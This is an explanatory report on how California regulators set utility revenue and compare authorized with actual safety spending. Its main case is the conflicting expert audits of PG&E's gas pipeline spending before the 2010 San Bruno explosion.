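# How US regulators compare the safety money utilities were authorized to collect with what they spent

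## How a utility's safety budget is set, and why it may be spent differently

On September 9, 2010, a 30-inch natural gas pipeline ruptured in a residential area of San Bruno, California, and the gas caught fire. Eight people died, and the fire destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70. The pipeline belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), one of the state's large investor-owned utilities. *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the state regulator, attributes the accident to a poorly welded section of pipe installed in 1956 and a pipeline safety program that had failed to find it. The accident also raised the question of whether customers had already paid for safety work that PG&E did not do.

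A US utility with a local monopoly cannot choose its own prices. A state commission sets them, largely from forecasts of what the utility will need to spend. In California, this is the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, or "the Commission"). The forecasts include safety work such as inspecting poles, replacing old pipe and trimming trees near power lines. Once the rates are set, the utility is usually free to spend the money differently, so it can spend more or less on a piece of safety work than the regulator authorized without breaking a rule.

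### The general rate case

In a proceeding called a general rate case, the Commission decides how much a utility may collect. Gas transmission lines like the one at San Bruno had a separate rate case, according to CapEdge's *Exhibit 13*, a copy of a PG&E annual report.

The utility first forecasts its costs by projecting from a base year, the last year for which it has recorded costs, to a test year, the first year the new rates will cover. For PG&E's 2017 rates, the base year was 2014 and the utility applied in September 2015. Most budgets in the forecast are a number of units of work multiplied by a cost per unit, according to the *Performance Audit of Pacific Gas & Electric Wildfire Mitigation Plan Expenditures* (2021), which the accounting firm Crowe carried out for the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, California's wildfire safety regulator. A hypothetical plan to inspect one million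 poles at $100 each would become a request for $100 million.

Consumer groups, local governments and environmental organizations can then contest the request by demanding documents, filing expert testimony and cross-examining the utility's witnesses before an administrative law judge. More than 20 parties may join a large case, and a decision usually comes about 18 months after the application (CPUC 2025). For example, the Public Advocates Office, which argues for customers from within the Commission, recommended cutting $4.66 billion over four years from the request of Southern California Edison, another large utility (*2025 SCE General Rate Case*).

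The judge may draft a decision on the contested items for the commissioners to vote on, or the parties may settle, in which case the commissioners decide whether the settlement is reasonable and in the public interest. In PG&E's case for 2011, the parties reached a settlement that resolved every issue but one, according to a compensation claim filed after the decision (Blake, 2011).

A decision also has to cover the years after the test year, which regulators call post-test years or attrition years. The large utilities filed every three years until the Commission lengthened the cycle to four in 2020. In its *Notice of Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Request* (2025), for example, PG&E asked for $1.237 billion more in revenue for the 2027 test year, then further increases of $1.014 billion for 2028, $1.075 billion for 2029 and $1.143 billion for 2030.

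For these later years the Commission often relies on a formula. The CPUC's *Safety-Related Spending Accountability Report for Pacific Gas and Electric* (2016) describes how this worked after PG&E's 2014 case. For expenses, the Commission raised the test-year total by 2.8% for 2015 and 2.9% for 2016. For capital projects, it used a seven-year average of past costs, and authorized capital spending fell from $3.5 billion in 2014 to $3.0 billion in 2015, then rose to $3.1 billion in 2016. The 2015 drop came from the averaging, not from an equal drop in PG&E's need for new equipment. An authorized figure for a later year may therefore not correspond to any specific list of work.

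### The revenue requirement

The product of a rate case is the revenue requirement, the total that the utility may collect from customers in a year:

revenue requirement = expenses + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

The definitions below come from the Commission's 2017 manual for its own analysts, which Mijares (2023), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Sara P. Mijares*, reproduced as an appendix. (The manual also subtracts income from other sources, such as the fees cable companies pay to hang lines on utility poles.)

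Expenses are the costs of running the business, such as wages, inspections, repairs, tree trimming, and administration. Customers pay each year's forecast expenses in that year, and investors earn no return on them.

Customers pay for long-lived equipment through depreciation. The utility spreads the cost of a pipe or transformer evenly over its expected life, so the annual charge is the original cost minus the equipment's value at the end of its life, divided by the years of service. Removing utility equipment often costs more than the scrap is worth, which makes the end value negative and raises the annual charge. Taxes here are the utility's own federal, state and local taxes.

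The rate base is the value of the investment on which investors may earn a return. It is mainly the original cost of plant in service minus the depreciation customers have already paid. Regulators also add working capital and subtract taxes the utility has postponed. California requires plant to be "used and useful", meaning built, in service and prudently chosen, before it enters the rate base. But the test year is a forecast, so rates also reflect plant the utility expects to build.

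The rate of return is a weighted average of what the utility pays for its capital. If *w* is each source's share of the total and *k* its cost, then

rate of return = (*w* × *k*) for debt + (*w* × *k*) for preferred stock + (*w* × *k*) for common stock

The cost of debt is easy to observe, but the cost of common stock is an estimate of what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. The Commission sets that estimate for the large utilities in a separate proceeding.

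Customers therefore pay for an expense, such as an inspection, all at once, but they pay for capital, such as a new pipe, a little each year for decades, plus a return to the people who financed it.

### A forecast, not an earmark

The formula does not tie revenue to particular jobs. CPUC staff explained that in the 2014 case, the Commission authorized money for broad types of work, which PG&E calls major work categories, such as "patrols and inspections", and left PG&E to divide it among projects through its internal budget. According to Crowe, budgets in a rate case are "not reconciled later with actual results". A utility also has a duty to spend what safe service requires, even if that exceeds the amount the Commission authorized.

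The best argument for letting utilities depart from their authorized budgets is that forecasts become outdated. A utility draws up its estimates at least two years before it spends the money, and the Commission may not issue its decision until after the spending has begun. It did not decide PG&E's 2014 case until August 2014, and by then PG&E was working to a budget based on its own guesses. Priorities also change for good reasons. PG&E spent $10.3 million, or 22%, more than authorized on patrols and inspections in 2014, partly because it began detailed annual inspections during the drought of those years in areas of high fire risk such as Santa Barbara County. Adding those inspections would have been harder if PG&E had been required to follow an old forecast exactly.

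If a utility had to return every dollar it saved, its managers would have little reason to look for cheaper ways of doing the work. Usually, shareholders keep any savings and bear the cost of any overruns until the next rate case. Customers benefit later because, as Flannelly (2026) notes in writing for the Public Advocates Office, lower costs feed into the next round of rates.

In its *Decision on Pacific Gas and Electric Company Test Year 2011 General Rate* (2011), the CPUC affirmed that reprioritizing is management's prerogative but also objected to it. In a rate case, opponents question the needs the utility describes, witnesses defend them, and the CPUC sets the revenue based on the result. If the utility then does something else, nobody has tested the substitute. The CPUC said that such changes, "justified or not", weaken the basis on which it had found the request reasonable. It was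 also uneasy about utilities citing the authorized amount as a reason to put work off.

The efficiency argument has a weakness too, because it holds only if the utility does the same work for less. In the invented example of a million poles at $100 each, a utility that spends $90 million may have inspected every pole at $90, which is a saving, or it may have inspected 900,000 poles at $100 and left 100,000 uninspected. The two cases look identical in a comparison of dollars authorized with dollars spent, and shareholders receive the same reward in both.

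In practice, the Commission lets utilities spend safety money differently from how it was authorized. But according to its staff, it closely examines requests to fund a program again after a utility has received funding for it and deferred it. Without that scrutiny, customers would pay twice for the same inspections.

California's legislature has since partly limited this freedom. Electric utilities must file wildfire mitigation plans, and one statute forbids them to divert revenue authorized for an approved plan to anything outside it. Another statute, from 2024, requires the CPUC to review after each rate case which costs differed from forecast and to adjust the next revenue requirement as appropriate. Both laws need enforcement, and in its 2026 *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Revise the General Rate Case Plan*, the CPUC was still asking what auditing, if any, it should do to make sure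 that wildfire money is spent on wildfire work.

### What underspending and overspending are worth

The following example uses invented numbers to show the incentives. In it, the utility collects exactly the revenue the Commission authorized, rates last four years, and there are no taxes.

If the Commission authorizes $100 million for an expense such as a year of inspections and the utility spends $90 million, the utility keeps the other $10 million as extra profit, because customers have paid the full $100 million. If the utility spends $110 million, it loses $10 million and cannot recover it later.

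Capital is slower. Suppose that the Commission authorizes $100 million for new pipe, that the pipe has a 40-year life and no scrap value, and that the rate of return is 8%. The utility installs only $80 million worth at the start of the first year. It does not pocket $20 million, because customers never paid that sum up front. What they do pay is depreciation and a return on $20 million of pipe that does not exist:

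| Year | Value of the missing pipe at start of year | Return at 8% | Depreciation | Total collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.0 million | $1.60 million | $0.50 million | $2.10 million |
| 2 | $19.5 million | $1.56 million | $0.50 million | $2.06 million |
| 3 | $19.0 million | $1.52 million | $0.50 million | $2.02 million |
| 4 | $18.5 million | $1.48 million | $0.50 million | $1.98 million |
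| Four years | | $6.16 million | $2.00 million | $8.16 million |

The utility never raised the $20 million, so it owes lenders and shareholders nothing for its use, and the whole $8.16 million is surplus. The surplus stops when the next rate case resets the rate base to match the plant that actually exists. The CPUC's *A Practical Guide to Utility Ratemaking* (2025) notes that one can compare a utility's actual rate base with its authorized one, which in this example would show the gap before the reset.

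A utility collects money for the pipe for four years if it skips the work in the first year, but for only one year if it skips the work in the fourth.

A utility that overspends on expense simply loses the money, but one that overspends on capital can later recover most of it and earn a return. If the utility installs $120 million of pipe when it was authorized $100 million, it receives nothing for the extra $20 million for four years and is worse off by the same $8.16 million. At the next rate case, if the Commission finds the extra pipe reasonable, its remaining value of $18 million goes into the rate base. Customers then repay that $18 million over the next 36 years, plus a return on the declining balance that totals about $26.6 million before any discounting for time.

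CPUC staff drew the same contrast in 2016, writing that cutting either kind of spending can raise profits in the short run, but that cutting capital lowers them in the long run and overspending on capital can raise them. However, most of a return compensates investors for tying up their money, so building more pipe makes shareholders richer only to the extent that the authorized return exceeds what they could get elsewhere at the same risk. If the Commission set the two returns exactly equal, utilities would have no long-run incentive to favor capital, but they could still gain in the short run by underspending.

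Inspections, leak surveys and routine repairs are mostly expenses, so a utility keeps whatever it doesn't spend on them. Replacing equipment is mostly capital spending, where the gain from delay is smaller and temporary. A utility tempted to skimp on safety would therefore have the most to gain by cutting the work that finds problems before they cause accidents.

### Costs that follow different rules

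For some activities, however, the Commission orders a balancing account, in which the utility compares the revenue authorized for the activity with its recorded cost and settles the difference later. With a one-way account, the utility refunds unspent money to customers, and shareholders cover any spending above the cap. With a two-way account, the utility also refunds unspent money, but it may charge customers for overspending if the Commission finds the extra cost reasonable.

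In the inspection example, either kind of account would return the unspent $10 million to customers and remove the reward for skipping poles. Flannelly cites a one-way account for tree trimming that the Commission adopted in PG&E's 2003 rate case in response to consistent underspending. A two-way account, however, also removes the utility's reason to control costs.

A memorandum account records costs that the approved budget does not cover, such as the cost of repairing a utility's systems after wildfires, storms and earthquakes. Recording a cost there lets the utility ask to recover it from customers later, but the utility must still persuade the Commission that customers should pay. If the utility had no such account in place when it spent the money, it normally cannot ask, because regulators do not generally reopen rates to cover past costs.

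In 2012, according to the Commission's manual, balancing and memorandum accounts covered 40% of PG&E's revenue requirement and between 44% and 54% at the other three large utilities. But the California State Auditor (2014) found that the Commission lacked adequate processes for monitoring balancing accounts. Flannelly argues that utilities now use both kinds of account for routine costs that they could forecast.

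A cost belongs in a memorandum account only if it is incremental, meaning that existing rates do not already cover it. This test is hard to apply. For example, a utility might include a line crew's wages in its general rate case forecast, then move the crew to fire-prevention work after a dry winter and record the same wages in a wildfire memorandum account. Customers already pay those wages through existing rates, so they would pay twice if the Commission let the utility recover them again. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 254, now limits wildfire memorandum accounts to costs that are both unforeseen and incremental to the authorized programs.

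Checking whether rates already cover a cost, or whether a utility underspent, requires an authorized amount to compare with, and often the Commission never stated one. It may have approved only a total for a whole line of business, especially where the parties settled. Someone must then use that total to estimate a figure for each activity, called an imputed adopted amount. Crowe reported that PG&E makes these estimates itself, breaking down costs that the Commission approved at a high level into figures for each major work category. For later years, the calculation applies a separate inflation factor to each component of the cost, such as labor, materials and medical benefits. This is not improper, but it means that the "authorized" figure in a table of authorized and actual spending may be the utility's own estimate of what the Commission would have authorized.

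### Three questions for an auditor

"Did the utility spend its safety money?" therefore runs together three questions, and each needs its own evidence.

An auditor can check whether a utility spent its safety money by comparing recorded spending with the authorized or imputed amount, provided that both figures cover the same activity over the same years.

An auditor cannot tell from spending alone whether a utility did the work. The auditor needs counts of poles inspected or miles of pipe replaced, and some reason to trust the counts. A utility can spend its entire $100 million budget and inspect only 800,000 poles because each inspection cost $125.

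To check whether a cost the utility now claims has already been paid for, the auditor has to compare it with the forecasts used to set existing rates. If those forecasts included the cost, the utility has no right to charge for it again, even if it did the work, spent the money and kept honest records of both.

Crowe's 2021 audit of PG&E separately examined whether spending complied with rate case funding, whether spending under the wildfire plans duplicated amounts already approved in the 2017 rate case, and whether spending complied with the plans themselves. Crowe concluded that PG&E met the last of these objectives and failed the other two. The last objective concerned spending under the plans, not physical verification of the work.

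## Two expert audits of PG&E's pipeline spending before San Bruno

After the San Bruno explosion, the Commission's safety staff commissioned an audit to find out whether PG&E had spent the money it collected for its gas transmission pipelines. The auditor, Gary Harpster of Overland Consulting, concluded that from 1997 to 2010 PG&E spent $156.5 million less than the Commission had authorized. PG&E hired its own expert, Matthew O'Loughlin of the consulting firm Brattle, who concluded that the company had spent $304 million more than authorized.

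Both experts used almost the same records of what PG&E spent. They disagreed about what the Commission had authorized, because in 13 of the 14 years it had approved settlements without a full breakdown of spending. Each expert therefore had to estimate the authorized amounts, called "imputed adopted amounts", and their estimates differed by about $425 million over the 14 years.

In January 2012 the Commission opened an investigation into whether PG&E had violated safety laws. Harpster testified for the Commission's staff and O'Loughlin for PG&E. Each side defended its own expert in its opening brief, the staff in *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division* (2013) and the utility in *Opening Brief of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2013).

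### What the experts compared

PG&E's gas transmission and storage business runs the large pipelines that bring gas in from the Oregon and Arizona borders, the local transmission lines that feed the distribution system, and gas storage. *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (2012) compares the authorized and recorded amounts for this business's capital spending and operations and maintenance (O&M) expenses. It leaves out customer accounts, sales and administration because they include no pipeline safety work.

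The experts agreed that PG&E recorded $1.616 billion of capital spending. Harpster estimated that the Commission had authorized $1.733 billion, and O'Loughlin estimated $1.355 billion, so the $378 million gap between their capital results comes entirely from these estimates. They differed over only two items in the O&M records, the cost of responding to the explosion and fuel for compressor stations.

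| | Harpster | O'Loughlin |
|---|---|---|
| O&M, 1997–2010 | $39.9 million under | $43.1 million over |
| All capital, 1997–2010 | $116.6 million under | $261.5 million over |
| Safety-related capital only | $35 million over (2003–2010) | $63.2 million over (2004–2010) |

The O&M results are not fully comparable because O'Loughlin's main comparison included customer accounts and sales. According to Harpster, O'Loughlin's overspending figure for the narrower set of costs was $19 million.

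In his first report, from December 2011, Harpster found that PG&E had underspent by $39.2 million on O&M and $95.4 million on capital. After O'Loughlin criticized these figures, Harpster accepted several corrections, and his estimate of the underspending rose. All four of his changes to the authorized capital amounts came from PG&E's expert, and together they added $21 million to the shortfall.

The last row of the table is a problem for the staff's argument that PG&E had "underspent for safety" by $156 million. That total covers all capital spending in the business, including projects with no particular safety purpose. PG&E pointed out that when both experts looked only at safety-related capital, they found that the company had spent more than the Commission authorized. Harpster did not update this narrower comparison after making his corrections.

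Neither expert, however, could separate safety-related O&M from other O&M. This gap matters more because O&M includes most inspections and leak surveys. PG&E could have overspent on new safety equipment while underspending on finding defects, and these totals would not show it.

### Estimating what the Commission had authorized

From 1997, PG&E and its customers negotiated gas transmission rates in a series of settlements called the Gas Accords. The parties agreed on rates or total revenue, and the Commission approved the result. PG&E said the parties never expected anyone to compare its spending later with amounts implicit in the settlements, or they would have written those amounts down. Both experts accepted that the comparison was unusual and took a lot of judgment, and Harpster agreed under cross-examination that for many years there was more than one reasonable method.

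O'Loughlin tried to find the spending that was built into the rates customers paid. He relied only on the settlements and material the Commission had when it approved them. Harpster wanted estimates that reflected what the service really cost. Where a settlement contained little or no cost information, he used PG&E's detailed forecasts, even if PG&E had prepared them later.

PG&E and the CPUC Consumer Protection and Safety Division both relied on the Commission decision that approved the settlement of PG&E's 2003 general rate case. PG&E cited the Commission's statement that a utility is generally neither required to spend the authorized amount nor limited to it. The Division cited the passage that follows, in which the Commission said it expected PG&E to maintain and upgrade its system in line with its forecast, and that PG&E's freedom to spend the revenue as it saw fit did not authorize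 it to defer maintenance. The Division's passage is a good reason to hold PG&E to its forecasts, but it does not make those forecasts amounts that the Commission authorized.

Estimates of authorized capital are also much more sensitive to error than estimates of authorized O&M, because customers pay for capital over decades. In the earlier invented example, $20 million of pipe added only $2.1 million to the first year's revenue requirement. Someone working backward from revenue to capital would therefore turn a $1 million error in revenue into an error of almost $10 million in capital. This helps explain why the experts' estimates differ by about 5% for O&M and by more than 20% for capital.

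The table below adds up the capital figures in Harpster's testimony by period, in millions of dollars. A minus sign means PG&E spent less than the expert's estimate of the authorized amount.

| Years | Recorded | Harpster's estimate | Variance | O'Loughlin's estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2002 | 429 | 451 | −22 | 485 | −56 |
| 2003 | 89 | 100 | −11 | 56 | +33 |
| 2004 | 81 | 142 | −61 | 142 | −61 |
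| 2005–2006 | 249 | 225 | +24 | 229 | +19 |
| 2007 | 158 | 153 | +5 | 107 | +51 |
| 2008–2010 | 610 | 662 | −52 | 335 | +275 |
| Total | 1,616 | 1,733 | −117 | 1,355 | +262 |

(Some rows do not add exactly because of rounding.)

All of the net capital overspending O'Loughlin found comes from the last three years. By his figures, PG&E spent about $13 million less than the Commission authorized from 1997 to 2007. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, a short summary of his work on the firm's website, says PG&E's spending "equaled or exceeded" the authorized amounts, which is true of his totals but not of every year.

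### 1997 to 2002: one forecast, two methods

Gas Accord I set rates for 1997 through 2002, and both experts started from the forecast in PG&E's 1996 general rate case. Their O&M estimates for the six years differ by $17 million, and about half of the difference comes from how they treated inflation in 1997. The parties had agreed that revenue in 1997 would match 1996, and that rates would then rise by 2.5% a year. O'Loughlin followed the agreement and kept O&M flat in 1997, while Harpster raised it by 2.5%, arguing at first that the estimate should reflect "realistic expectations rather than negotiated concessions".

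PG&E was right about this, because customers paid the rates that the parties negotiated. But the change would have increased PG&E's underspending by about $12 million. Harpster calculated that keeping O&M flat in 1997 would lower authorized O&M by $8.7 million over the six years and raise authorized capital by $21 million. Capital would rise because revenue was fixed, so any revenue that O&M did not use was available to support capital spending.

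To estimate capital, Harpster built a model of the revenue requirement and solved for the yearly spending at which PG&E would earn exactly its authorized return. After the corrections, this came to $75.2 million a year. O'Loughlin assumed that the value of PG&E's plant and its yearly depreciation both grew at the same pace as its rates, and then used an accounting identity:

capital spending = increase in net plant + depreciation

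For 1998, he put the increase in net plant at $31.8 million and depreciation at $55.2 million. He then added $14 million for equipment to control nitrogen oxides, which the parties had listed separately, for a total of about $101 million.

Harpster accepted the identity but rejected the assumption that net plant grows with rates. Net plant consists mostly of what PG&E paid for equipment in the past, and inflation does not change the price of a pipe the company has already bought. The assumption therefore overstated the authorized capital. This worked against PG&E, because O'Loughlin's estimate for these years was $34 million higher than Harpster's, which raised the shortfall from $22 million to $56 million.

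### 2003: a settlement with no cost data

For 2003, the parties extended the 2002 rates by a year. Regulators call this kind of agreement a "black box" settlement because it sets rates without specifying which costs they cover.

O'Loughlin reasoned that if rates did not change, neither did the costs implicit in them. He reused his O&M figure for 2002 and calculated that $56 million in capital spending would have kept the rate base and revenue requirement level. Harpster put capital spending at $100 million, using a detailed forecast for 2003 that PG&E filed that January in its next rate case. Because of these different methods, Harpster found that PG&E had underspent by about $11 million on capital and $11 million on O&M, while O'Loughlin found that it had overspent by $33 million and $4 million.

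PG&E objected that the parties and the Commission could not have relied on a forecast that did not exist when they settled. The Commission had even refused one party's request to review cost information before approving the rates. Harpster answered that it was "just not plausible" that anyone had used a 1996 forecast to judge the 2003 rates reasonable. The staff added that PG&E had expanded its transmission system by 218 million cubic feet a day in 2002, so the 1996 forecast described a smaller system.

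Harpster's forecast is probably the better guide to what PG&E needed to spend in 2003. O'Loughlin's estimate is closer to what the parties agreed to, but the agreement listed no costs, so the estimate is a guess at what they would have written down.

### 2004: the year the Commission stated the amounts

The parties did not settle the case for 2004. The Commission's decision specified the authorized O&M and capital, so the experts did not have to impute them. Both found that PG&E had underspent by about $70 million, of which $61 million was capital and $8 million was O&M.

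This finding is the most reliable in the dispute. It accounts for more than 40% of Harpster's total, and the CPUC Consumer Protection and Safety Division offered that as a reason to trust the rest of his work. The inference is weak, because agreement in a year with stated amounts does not validate his estimates for years without them. Part of the shortfall may also have been a delay. By Harpster's figures, PG&E spent $29 million more on capital over the next three years than the Commission had authorized. A project that slips from 2004 to 2005 appears as underspending in one year and overspending in the next, and comparing dollars cannot distinguish it from one that PG&E canceled.

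### 2005 to 2007: agreement, then a later forecast

The next settlement came with detailed costs for 2005, and the experts' estimates for 2005 and 2006 are within about $2 million a year of each other. Both experts found that PG&E overspent on capital and underspent on O&M.

Their estimates of authorized capital differed again for 2007. O'Loughlin applied the growth in settlement revenue and estimated $107 million. Harpster estimated $153 million, using a forecast that PG&E filed in March 2007 for the following rate case. He testified that he was not claiming the forecast "was literally in rates" in January 2007. According to PG&E, he admitted that his figure was about $38 million more than the amount in rates that year.

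The concession is large but easy to miss, because Harpster's method still shows PG&E slightly overspending in 2007. If he had used the amount in rates, he would have found $38 million less underspending over the 14 years.

### 2008 to 2010: the same spending against different baselines

The experts disagreed most about the three years that ended with the explosion, which are also the most important. PG&E recorded $610.1 million in capital spending over those years. Gas Accord IV specified no amounts for capital, so whether PG&E overspent or underspent depends on which estimate of the authorized amount is used.

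| Baseline | Estimated authorized capital | Recorded spending minus baseline | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Loughlin, from settlement revenue | $335.3 million | +$274.8 million | +82% |
| PG&E's March 2007 forecast for all three years | about $572 million | about +$38 million | +7% |
| PG&E's own budget method | about $616 million | about −$6 million | −1% |
| Harpster, from forecasts made in 2007 and 2010 | $662.2 million | −$52.1 million | −8% |

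The second baseline, which no side proposed, applies Harpster's method consistently. Harpster used PG&E's March 2007 forecast for 2008 and 2009, but for 2010 he substituted $190 million from a forecast that PG&E filed in March 2010, when the year had already begun and PG&E's rates were more than two years old. The 2007 forecast had put 2010 capital spending at about $100 million, down from $250 million for 2009, and the CPUC Consumer Protection and Safety Division defended his decision to replace this "unusually low" figure.

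PG&E accused Harpster of changing methods from case to case, almost always in ways that raised his estimate. Harpster agreed under cross-examination that he had replaced the 2010 figure because the original would have been too low. With the original figure, his $52 million of capital underspending for 2008–2010 would have been about $38 million of overspending. If he had also used the amount in rates for 2007, the $117 million shortfall over 14 years would have become an excess of roughly $12 million. His finding of capital underspending therefore depends on two forecasts that the Commission did not have when it set the rates, but his O&M finding of $39.9 million does not.

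O'Loughlin's baseline is hard to believe because it implies that PG&E accepted rates for 2008 that covered only $90 million of capital spending, just after forecasting that it would need $222 million, and then spent $217 million anyway. Harpster called the claim of 82% overspending "not credible". He asked PG&E for any internal document showing that it had spent far more than authorized in these years, and PG&E replied that it knew of none.

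The absence of documents is significant but not conclusive. O'Loughlin testified that PG&E was more likely to have compared its spending with its budgets, and managers had no reason to track an authorized amount that nobody had calculated. But PG&E's argument about the settlements also undercuts his method. PG&E told the Commission that the settlements contained so few costs because the Commission had approved them for reasons that had little or nothing to do with the cost of service. If so, the settlement revenue does not include an implied capital budget, and solving an equation for one will produce a number that nobody agreed to.

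PG&E's own figure of about $616 million came from its answers to Harpster's data requests, in which it used its budgets to estimate the authorized amounts. The CPUC Consumer Protection and Safety Division treated this as further proof of underspending and put the shortfall at $3.5 million, although the division's own totals imply about $6 million. Either amount is trivial, and spending close to a budget doesn't show whether the budget matched what customers were paying for.

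There is no reliable authorized amount for capital in these three years, because O'Loughlin's estimate is implausibly low and Harpster's relies partly on a forecast from the wrong year. A reader who quotes either result should also quote the baseline behind it.

### The cost of the explosion

The recorded O&M spending for 2010 is itself disputed. PG&E spent $21.8 million of O&M that year in connection with the explosion. O'Loughlin included this amount and found that PG&E had exceeded the authorized amount by $19.9 million. Without it, his figures would show about $2 million of underspending.

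Harpster excluded the money because he considered it the direct result of PG&E's violations of safety rules. O'Loughlin testified that PG&E would have incurred some of the cost anyway. But he conceded that his O&M total for 2010 was more than $15 million higher than for any other year he had studied.

Money spent responding to an accident should not count in PG&E's favor if the question is whether it used its money to prevent accidents. O'Loughlin may be right that part of the $21.8 million was ordinary work, but he would need to identify that part. Removing the full amount cuts his estimate of PG&E's O&M overspending for the 14 years from $43.1 million to $21.3 million.

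### Earnings above the authorized return

The experts did agree that the business earned more than its authorized return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of what shareholders have invested. From 1999 to 2010, the Commission authorized returns of 10.6% to 11.4% for gas transmission and storage. Harpster calculated that the business earned 14.3% on average, and O'Loughlin calculated 14.6%. Harpster estimated that it collected $435 million more than it needed to earn its authorized return, and O'Loughlin estimated $479.5 million.

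The return in Harpster's figures varied widely from year to year. It reached 23.5% in 2001, when the surplus was $132 million, and fell to 8.2% in 2003, the only year the business earned less than its authorized return. In the three years before the explosion, the return was between 13.3% and 14.7%.

A surplus can come from higher revenue or lower costs, and only lower costs could be a sign of skipped work. O'Loughlin calculated that revenue had exceeded the authorized level by $515.5 million, which is more than the entire surplus and could explain it without any underspending. Harpster put the excess revenue at only $244 million.

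Most of the difference comes from Line 401, which PG&E built in the early 1990s to expand its pipeline route from the Oregon border. The parties to Gas Accord I had phased its cost into some customers' rates. O'Loughlin inferred that the authorized revenue included only about half of the line's cost, and so left out $236 million. Harpster answered that other customers' rates covered the cost in full, and that the phase-in only reflected how much of the line each group would use.

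According to the CPUC Consumer Protection and Safety Division, O'Loughlin conceded under cross-examination that the Commission had approved rates to recover all $736 million of the line's cost. He then argued that PG&E had still risked not filling the pipeline. The staff confronted him with his 2001 testimony in a federal case that Line 401 and the older line beside it were already running at full capacity.

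Harpster has the stronger case on this point. If he is right, about $191 million of the $435 million surplus he calculated came from something other than extra revenue. Skipped pipeline work could explain only part of that $191 million, because the surplus reflects every cost of the business, including taxes and administration, and Harpster estimated O&M underspending at only $39.9 million. Unbuilt plant would also have contributed to the surplus. He found that PG&E's actual rate base averaged $62 million below the authorized level. At the pre-tax return of about 12% in his worksheets, customers would have paid about $7.6 million a year in return and taxes on investment PG&E had not made.

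PG&E argued that the Gas Accords allowed and even anticipated such earnings, and that it should not be penalized for responding to incentives the Commission had approved. O'Loughlin attributed much of the surplus to storage, where PG&E sold services that let customers leave gas on its system or borrow it for a time. Harpster replied that these services rely heavily on the transmission pipelines, and that transmission customers paid about 88% of the authorized storage revenue.

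PG&E replied more broadly that no line of business should be judged in isolation. O'Loughlin testified that PG&E sets budgets across the whole company according to its operating priorities and does not limit each business to the revenue it brings in. Other parts of the company had done less well than gas transmission, and PG&E argued that its overall return was consistent with its authorized return.

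This fairly answers the charge that the surplus must have gone to shareholders. O'Loughlin admitted that he could not trace the surplus, and the staff did not trace it either. But the answer also implies that PG&E did not treat the money it collected for gas transmission as belonging to gas transmission. The CPUC Consumer Protection and Safety Division found that in 2010 PG&E took money from each business, including gas transmission, for a reserve that it assigned to distribution and nuclear generation. The staff found no case before the explosion in which PG&E had moved money into gas transmission to make the system safer.

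O'Loughlin also did not address a large part of Harpster's report, in which Harpster used internal documents to show that PG&E cut its pipeline maintenance and inspection budgets from 2008 to 2010. O'Loughlin testified that this was because PG&E had not asked him to.

### How the Commission ruled

Based on the audit, the staff recommended that the Commission make PG&E use up "previously authorized ratepayer funds" before it asked customers for more. The recommendation makes sense only if Harpster was right that some of those funds were left over.

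No Commission ruling is known to adopt either expert's total. In December 2012, before the two sides filed their briefs, the Commission issued D.12-12-030, which divided the cost of testing and replacing old pipelines between PG&E and its customers. As the CPUC Consumer Protection and Safety Division noted, the Commission wrote in that decision that it had "routinely approved" PG&E's requests for pipe replacement money, and it contrasted the careful planning of the 1980s with the PG&E of the early 2000s.

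The rule against retroactive ratemaking normally prevents customers from reclaiming money that a utility did not spend as authorized, so this criticism did not get them their money back. But the Commission made the new rate increases subject to refund until it had decided its investigations of PG&E, and it did not rule out further adjustments.

The Commission decided the San Bruno investigation in April 2015, in D.15-04-023, and penalized PG&E for safety violations. It did not have to settle how much it had authorized PG&E to spend in 2008 to impose that penalty, and citing either $156.5 million or $304 million as the Commission's own finding would be a mistake.

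### The 2013 audit of gas distribution

Overland also audited PG&E's gas distribution business, which runs the smaller pipes that carry gas to homes and other buildings. Van Derbeken's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*, in the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that the auditors concluded PG&E left unspent more than $50 million that it had collected from 1999 to 2010 to fix and maintain these pipes. PG&E underspent even though it made over $100 million of emergency repairs in the years around the explosion.

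The auditors also found that from 2003 to 2010, PG&E collected $202 million more for distribution than it was entitled to earn. That figure includes both the shortfall in pipe spending and savings on bill collection and administration, so it does not measure unspent safety money alone. Overland said it could not determine exactly how PG&E had used the money.

Overland blamed ineffective executives who focused too much on containing costs. It also cited a 2011 internal PG&E audit that found the company was not tracking follow-up tests on 10% of reported gas leaks and had no record of any repair for 5% of them.

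Van Derbeken quoted a PG&E spokeswoman who disputed some of the findings and said that in recent years the company had spent more on system improvements than it received from customers. Her spending claim and Overland's finding could both be true, since Overland's comparison ended in 2010. PG&E had also settled its general rate cases for 2003 and 2007, so Overland probably had to estimate at least some of the authorized amounts for distribution too. The $50 million figure therefore calls for the same caution as Harpster's transmission figures. No expert for PG&E appears to have published a competing calculation.

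## Internal budgets and records of work done

Harpster's audit of PG&E's gas transmission business also contained evidence that does not depend on estimates of the authorized amounts. He obtained PG&E's internal budget papers for the years before the San Bruno explosion, along with counts of the pipe it had replaced and inspected. The CPUC Consumer Protection and Safety Division and the Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2013), the forerunner of the Public Advocates Office, each quoted this material at length in a March 2013 brief. Both divisions were arguing against PG&E and chose quotations that supported their case, but PG&E did not challenge the main findings of this part of the audit.

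### Budgets requested, approved and spent

Many of the papers concern integrity management, the federally required program for finding and repairing defects in pipelines in areas where a failure would do the most harm. PG&E had to assess 975 miles of pipe in these "high consequence areas" by December 2012. Each year its gas transmission business asked for money for this program and for maintenance, and senior management approved less than it asked for. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates compiled the figures below, in millions of dollars, from the audit.

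| | First request | Approved budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity management, 2008 | 23.4 | 16.4 | 15.2 |
| Integrity management, 2009 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 15.5 |
| Integrity management, 2010 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 16.9 |
| Maintenance, 2008 | 67.7 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Maintenance, 2009 | 61.1 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Maintenance, 2010 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 71.6 |

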